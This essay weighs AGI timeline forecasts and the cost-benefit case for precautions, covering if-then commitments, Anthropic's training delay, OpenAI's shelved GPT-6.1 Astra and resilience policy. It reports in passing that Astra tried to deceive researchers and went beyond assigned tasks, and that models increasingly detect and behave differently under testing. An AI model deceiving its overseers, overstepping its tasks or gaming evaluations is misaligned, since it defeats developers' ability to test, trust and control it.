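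People also disagree when they forecast the same thing. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different median dates for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median around that time was 2027. Erdil has since moved his dates earlier, but his median for the full automation of remote work is still 2045. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions cause only part of the disagreement. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

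### Who has to prove what

A forecast that AGI will almost certainly not arrive by 2036 needs evidence, just as a forecast of early arrival does. Sceptics sometimes say that everyone should assume AGI is far away until the people who predict it soon prove their case. That rule works in a criminal court, where the accused goes free unless the prosecution proves its charge, but forecasting has no such default.

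A more modest claim needs less support. Shah and colleagues claim only that powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. They name two developments that would prove them wrong about today's methods. Progress could slow drastically before AI becomes dangerous, or a new approach could replace the current one. To defend their claim, they only have to show that neither development is close to certain, whereas someone who says that AGI by 2030 is likely has to show that both are fairly improbable.

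The further a numerical forecast is from a reasonable starting point, the more evidence it needs. Bayes' rule can express this in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

If the starting probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, raising it to 65% requires evidence that is about 22 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Lowering it to 0.4% requires equally strong evidence against arrival by then. A very low probability can therefore need as much support as a high one.

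A low probability needs little support when the claim is very specific, such as that AGI will arrive in March 2029, or when it covers a short period. With f at 1/300 and 70 years of failure by the end of 2026, the formula in Davidson's report gives a chance of about 1% that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2030. Someone who knew nothing about present AI could reasonably defend that figure.

People who do know about present AI have to take it into account. Raising the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 from 1% to about 10%, roughly the lowest figure that 80,000 Hours considers reasonable, requires evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. The current abilities of AI are probably evidence of that strength. It is reasonable to think that at least nine in ten of the ways AGI could fail to arrive by then would have left AI much less capable in 2026 than it is.

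A probability of 40% is harder to justify. From the same starting point, it requires evidence that is about 60 times as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 as if it won't. If the starting point is four times as high, as it might be when attempts are measured by compute, the required ratio falls to about 15. Success in mathematics and coding can't easily provide all of that evidence, because we would expect the same success if premise 4 were false. Progress on work that no machine can check should raise the forecast more than another mathematical proof would.

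## Precaution when the date is unknown

Premise 6 is that the stakes are high, so even a modest probability of early AGI is a reason to prepare now. Whether that follows depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the preparation. A precaution is an action taken against a possible severe harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. A research grant and a worldwide pause are both precautions, but a pause needs far stronger support.

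### When preparing pays

Let p be the probability that AGI arrives early and L the loss to expect if it does and nobody has prepared. Let r be the share of that loss that preparation would avoid, and C its cost. Preparing now pays if

p · r · L > C.

Suppose that C is 1, r is 5% and L is 1,000. Preparation then pays if p is above 1/(0.05 × 1,000), or 2%.

L is an expected loss, so it already includes the possibility that early AGI does no harm. For example, a 10% chance of losing 10,000 gives an L of 1,000. The loss also doesn't have to be human extinction. If C is a billion dollars, L is a trillion dollars, or roughly 1% of what the world produces in a year.

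Most of the disputed forecasts for AGI are above 2%. Davidson's method, which ignores how capable AI has become, gives 8% by 2036, and Todd gives 40% for the next few years. Although these estimates are far apart, someone who accepts either one should pay for this preparation, but someone who accepts the estimate of 0.4% by 2043 should not.

Much less is known about r than about p, because nobody has data on how much harm from AGI a given safety measure would prevent. If r is 0.5% instead of 5%, the threshold for p rises from 2% to 20%. If the measure makes things worse, r is negative and no value of p can justify it. The best ideas also tend to be funded first, so each further billion probably prevents less harm than the one before. The rule therefore has to be applied to each measure separately, and high stakes alone don't show that any measure is worth its cost.

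### Why lead time matters

Preparation that isn't finished when AGI arrives may prevent nothing. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build. If work starts at the end of 2026, the safeguard is ready at the end of 2029, and a two-year delay pushes that to the end of 2031. The delay matters only if AGI arrives in 2030 or 2031, so the relevant p is the probability that it arrives in those two years.

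If that probability is 10%, starting now avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. Waiting also has some value, because new evidence might show by the end of 2028 that the safeguard is unnecessary. If there is a 60% chance of that, waiting saves 0.6 of the cost on average. Starting now is still much better in this example, and it would still be better if the chance of arrival in those two years were only 1.5%.

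The same reasoning counts against slow projects for anyone who expects AGI very soon. The three-year safeguard does nothing if AGI arrives in 2028. A forecaster who thinks AGI will probably arrive within two years should favour measures that companies can adopt within months.

### Stronger principles

Some versions of the precautionary principle require no more than this rule. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A measure that passes the test above is cost-effective, so the declaration rules out only the objection that the danger is unproven.

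Other versions reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe. The AI Futures Project takes this kind of position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the main goal should be to prevent "existentially dangerous" AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. This standard includes neither p nor the downsides of waiting. The simple rule can give the same answer if L is so large that any plausible downside of waiting is small by comparison, but that claim about L then needs its own defence.

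The most extreme version of precaution forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. It can't guide decisions, because the alternative might cause a catastrophe too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If a slight chance of catastrophe were enough to forbid building AI, it would also be enough to forbid pausing. Premise 6 doesn't depend on this extreme version, because it needs only the simple rule.

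### The evidence dilemma

The rule assumes that people can estimate r and L, but the evidence for these estimates tends to arrive late. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, AI may cause harm before the data arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" and makes no policy recommendations.

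Testing before release provides limited evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, and that models have become better at telling a test from real use. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. In 2025 several companies added extra safeguards to new models before releasing them because they had no proof that the models would help novices make biological weapons but could not rule it out.

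*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) starts from the dilemma. It suggests gathering evidence while also changing companies' incentives without regulating them directly, for example by encouraging insurance. An insurer has to put a price on uncertain harm and can change that price every year as evidence comes in.

A catastrophe is the worse side of the dilemma because nobody can undo it, whereas a legislature can repeal a useless rule. Repeal can take decades, though. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give airline regulation as an example of rules that cost a great deal without improving safety. The United States kept those rules for 40 years, until 1978.

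### DeepMind's answer

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases a technology in stages, watches for problems and tightens its safeguards where it finds them. This works for harms that society can survive and learn from, but not for those so severe that the first case is a disaster. During the Manhattan Project, for instance, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they had to settle the question by calculation before the first test.

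Shah and colleagues expect that AGI could cause harm on that scale, and they try to prepare without guessing at every possible danger. One of the three parts of their approach is to develop "anytime" methods, which a company could put in place quickly when needed. Some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready if AGI arrives by 2030. DeepMind therefore gives priority to methods that fit the way companies already train and run models, even if those methods are imperfect.

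For example, a company can monitor a model's actions and limit which tools and files it can use, as it would with an employee it did not fully trust. It can also have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, who might otherwise miss them. Shah and colleagues still think slower projects deserve some investment, such as developing a better scientific theory of how neural networks learn.

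The second part of the answer is to defer work on dangers that no foreseeable improvement in AI would bring about. This includes most work on superintelligence and on the possibility that a model's goals change as it forms new concepts while running. The work is deferred because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability works. In terms of the rule, this is a bet that r will be higher later, with little risk that the work will come too late.

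The third part, their assumption that capabilities rise without large jumps, makes that bet reasonable. If the assumption holds, the dangers they defer addressing should become visible in advance, in models not yet capable enough to cause them.

### If progress accelerates

Progress without jumps can still be very fast if AI speeds up research. According to 80,000 Hours, this feedback might fit three to five years of progress into less than one. A danger that would have been visible three years ahead would then be visible less than a year ahead.

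Deferral still works only if safety research speeds up enough. Suppose that at the old pace a danger becomes visible 24 months ahead and a safeguard takes 12 months to develop. If AI progress becomes four times as fast, the warning shrinks to six months, and safety research must be at least twice as fast to finish in time.

Some of the work may be impossible to speed up, such as hiring guards, building a secure facility or passing a law. If this takes four of the twelve months, the other eight months of work have to fit into the remaining two months of warning, so safety research must be four times as fast. If AI progress becomes more than six times as fast, the warning is shorter than four months, and the work can't be finished in time however fast the research is.

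Shah and colleagues see this problem and propose using AI for safety research as well. They expect both fields to benefit about equally for a while, because both involve running experiments and preparing data, but they find it hard to predict which will gain more in the long term. The models that Baig and colleagues tested could barely distinguish good safety proposals from poor ones, which already gives some reason for concern. If AI speeds up coding more than judgement, safety research that depends on judgement could fall behind.

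The plan also requires people to notice the acceleration. Gradual progress gives them warning only if somebody is measuring the right thing at the time. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) identified the addition by comparing successive versions of the prospectus.

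### From monitoring to a pause

Precautions differ a great deal in what they cost and in how easily people can undo them.

| Conduct | Main cost | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | Money, chips and researchers' time | Very easy, and the findings remain useful |
| Commitments triggered by measured capability | Little at first, then safeguards, a delayed release or a halt | Easy, since a company can rewrite its own policy |
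| Paced development | Weeks or months of revenue and progress | A company can speed up again but can't recover the time |
| A pause | Benefits for everyone while it lasts, and perhaps a lead over countries that don't join | Easy to end, but hard to agree on again |

Under the rule, each of these has its own threshold. With L at 1,000 again and invented costs, research that costs 1 and avoids 5% of the loss is worthwhile if the probability is above 2%. Pacing that costs 20 and avoids 10% is worthwhile above 20%, and a pause that costs 200 and avoids 40% is worthwhile only above 50%. The argument for preparing "now" can therefore justify the research without justifying the pause.

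Reversibility matters because forecasts of AGI change so much from year to year. When two measures look about equally good, it makes sense to choose the one that people can drop if the forecast is wrong. The same applies to building AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that once a company publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall them. A month's delay before publication is much easier to correct.

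### Commitments with a trigger

People who disagree about timelines can still agree on what to do if a particular capability appears. These agreements are called if-then commitments. For example, a developer might commit to tightening security, restricting access and monitoring use if tests show that its model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Suppose that p is 10% today. If pacing means losing 20, it isn't worthwhile, because it avoids an expected loss of only 10. If a test result then raises p to 50%, the same pacing avoids an expected loss of 50 and is clearly worthwhile. A commitment lets a company put off pacing until then. It also settles the decision before a finished model and waiting customers make restraint harder.

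Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues compare them. Under the strictest provisions, as written, OpenAI would halt further development at its "Critical" level until its safeguards met a specified standard. Meta would not release a model at its "High" level and would stop developing one at its "Critical" level.

The plans mostly lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are usual in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, and a study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies kept them unevenly. Tests can also miss a capability, especially if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a missed capability would not trigger the planned precautions.

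### Anthropic's threshold

Waiting for measurements to trigger precautions can also be too slow. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. According to Zinner, the company can meet it in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says it is not close to this. The other is to "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving twice as fast as they otherwise would. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

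On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a new version of its prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the one in the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

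Others thought the company had been slow. Cotra concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

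Acting on expectations is sensible when measurements lag behind the work they describe, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted some of its forecasts from METR's published study. A company free to act on its expectations could also decide that it does not expect to cross a threshold.

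Meeting the threshold has fairly modest consequences. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and reports that outsiders review. None of the plans Zinner describes requires it to slow down. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

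### Two companies hold back

However, Anthropic slowed down a little. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

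Lifland estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. The AI Futures Project's model gave a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated delay is so short because Anthropic continues its other research and can apply any discoveries once pretraining starts.

Those two or three days are a poor measure of what the delay achieves, because its stated purpose is to improve safeguards. Six weeks of work that prevented the theft of a dangerous model would be worthwhile even if AGI arrived no later. The estimate does show that companies can't gain much time for everyone else by postponing individual training runs.

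Amodei also announced an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. He suggests that the law should require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for these waiting periods are much larger than for the training delay:

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
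|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the second row rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A waiting period interrupts research feedback by delaying when each new model starts helping to build the next one, and these delays can add up.

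Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving up anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, an employee would probably expose it. The chance of exposure gives some reassurance, but an outside auditor would give more.

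OpenAI's precaution followed a more direct warning. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites reports that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and went beyond the tasks they had given it.

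This is close to how an if-then commitment should work. A test found a problem, and OpenAI cancelled a product it had been about to sell. It lost little by doing so, since it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November. A company that cancels a release can also still use the model internally, where it could misbehave or speed up research.

### False alarms and lost benefits

A rule with a threshold of 2% will produce many false alarms. If p is 2%, the preparation will be unnecessary 49 times out of 50. That doesn't make it a mistake, just as a year without a fire doesn't make buying insurance a mistake. But the comparison holds only while preparing takes little money and effort, and false alarms do harm of their own.

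One of these is lost credibility. Forecasters have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and each failed date gives people a reason to ignore the next. If fewer companies and governments respond to a warning, r falls and the threshold rises. Someone who calls for expensive measures in 2027 and turns out to be wrong may find it much harder to get support in 2032. This is a good reason to tie expensive measures to test results instead of dates.

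Shah and colleagues add that early safeguards rest on limited evidence and are therefore more likely to backfire. Researchers might spend years on a method that later proves impossible, out of proportion or unnecessary. Lawmakers need better evidence than research funders do, because a failed law can keep doing damage, while failed research wastes money.

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else. If he is right, a long delay will lead to deaths that AI-assisted treatments could have prevented.

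The rule can include these losses in C. Suppose that AGI would bring benefits of 100 a year and that a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than one percentage point. It lowers that probability only if people use the year to develop better safeguards. Otherwise, the same danger arrives a year later, and so do the benefits.

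### Tiny probabilities

When a loss is enormous, multiplying it by even a tiny probability can justify almost any sacrifice. If L is 10¹⁵, a one-in-a-billion chance of AGI next year and an r of 5% still give an expected saving of 50,000. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

At such tiny probabilities, estimates of r are useless. A precaution with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a vast loss might be just as likely to cause one, and no evidence could show whether it is. Such calculations can justify anything because their inputs can't be checked.

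The modest case for preparing doesn't rely on them. Its p is a few percent or more, and its L can be as small as a trillion dollars. A simple check is to cap L at a loss people have some experience of, such as a severe war or pandemic, and see whether a measure still passes, as research and monitoring probably would.

A long pause might not be justified if the probability of catastrophe, p, is small. Some supporters of a long pause count the extinction of humanity and the loss of all future generations in the harm, L. If L is that large, almost any positive p justifies the pause, so the argument no longer depends on forecasts. The AI Futures Project has a better argument available, because it rests on two claims that could turn out to be false and that people can check against evidence. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think that companies are not on track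 to align one.

### When one developer stops

Shah and colleagues warn that developers who hold back may not accomplish much if an incautious one races ahead. One company's safeguards may also do little, since a criminal they block can switch to another company's less secure model.

A comment on StanislavKrym's post uses a numerical example to argue against a company stopping alone. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If it stops and the rival builds the AI instead, the chance of things going well falls by 20 percentage points, by the company's own estimate.

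Slowing down is a less drastic choice. If it raised the company's own figure from 80% to 85%, it would be worth doing as long as the chance of losing the lead was below 20%. The limit comes from solving

0.85 · (1 − q) + 0.60 · q > 0.80,

where q is the chance that the rival gets there first. If the company rated its rival at 75% instead of 60%, it could accept a q of up to 50%. The more a company distrusts its competitors, the more reason it has to keep racing. Each company also judges its own carefulness, and if all of them think they are the safest, all of them will race.

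In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's original prospectus as saying that the company would not slow frontier development on its own and would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research. On that reading, the delay a month later was a small exception to the company's stated position.

Amodei thinks that one company can still influence the others. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", responsible practices attract good employees, so competitors copy the practices. When new staff say they joined because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also spurs its competitors on by building ever more capable models. He considers even the best current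 practices badly inadequate.

A law would apply to every company in a country at once. Amodei proposes one that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with about the same access as employees. It would also include a waiting period and some control over the pace of development. Lifland fully supports the first three measures but thinks the whole package is too weak. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States does not have a lead that long. Amodei estimates that its lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Losing six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that.

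Lifland would therefore pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that it is possible to build AI safely.

Both men expect extremely capable AI within a few years, so they disagree mostly about r and little about p. Amodei believes that careful work at a somewhat slower pace can make the risks "very small", while Lifland thinks it would leave most of them in place. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his view instead of arguing for it. Evidence about how well alignment methods work on more capable models might settle the disagreement, but better forecasts of AGI would not.

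### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the choice between pacing and pausing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They want policymakers to focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks. They think drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

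A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, also called *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists four groups of measures they recommend:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical skills and policy expertise that effective defences require;
- taking steps that help however AI develops;
- taking further steps that make sense if AI stays under human control.

Their main objection to restriction is that it depends on a single point of control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay in the same debate, calls attempts to stop the spread of AI "brittle" for this reason. Restriction fails if one dangerous model leaks or a foreign company publishes an equally capable one. Resilience spreads the defences across society. An attacker with a leaked model can do less damage if hospitals, banks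 and power companies have all fixed their software.

Downes, a commentator on technology and education, summarises three further objections to extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of anticipated but undemonstrated harms, limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal processes of government. These drawbacks are serious and belong in C, even though they are hard to quantify.

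Resilience measures do well under the simple rule. Better computer security and faster detection of epidemics are useful even without AGI, so their value doesn't depend on a high p, and people can fund them without first agreeing on a timeline.

Critics have attacked the reasoning more than the recommendations. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It adds that the policy conclusions may be right because AI is not normal, which makes it especially important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

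Resilience is difficult in practice because it requires many more people to act. A government can restrict a handful of AI companies much more easily than it can get thousands of hospitals and water companies to update their systems. The later Knight essay admits that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. It says this is because the federal government is sluggish and because intervening against AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large. It warns that governments that neglect resilience now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

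Resilience also can't deal with every kind of harm, since it suits attacks and accidents that society can recover from. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Resilience measures might make this less likely, for example by closing security holes that an AI could exploit, but there may be no recovery afterwards. Someone who takes that danger seriously needs safeguards on the models themselves.

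The two approaches can support each other. Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including resilience, because each layer will sometimes fail. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them. A waiting period could give defenders time to do this if they had access to the new model during it.

The long lead times of resilience work suggest that it is urgent if AGI is near, although it is sometimes presented as the patient alternative for people who doubt that. An AI company can add a monitoring system within months, but replacing old software across a country's hospitals and power stations could easily take five years. If AGI may arrive around 2030, much of that work would have to start now.
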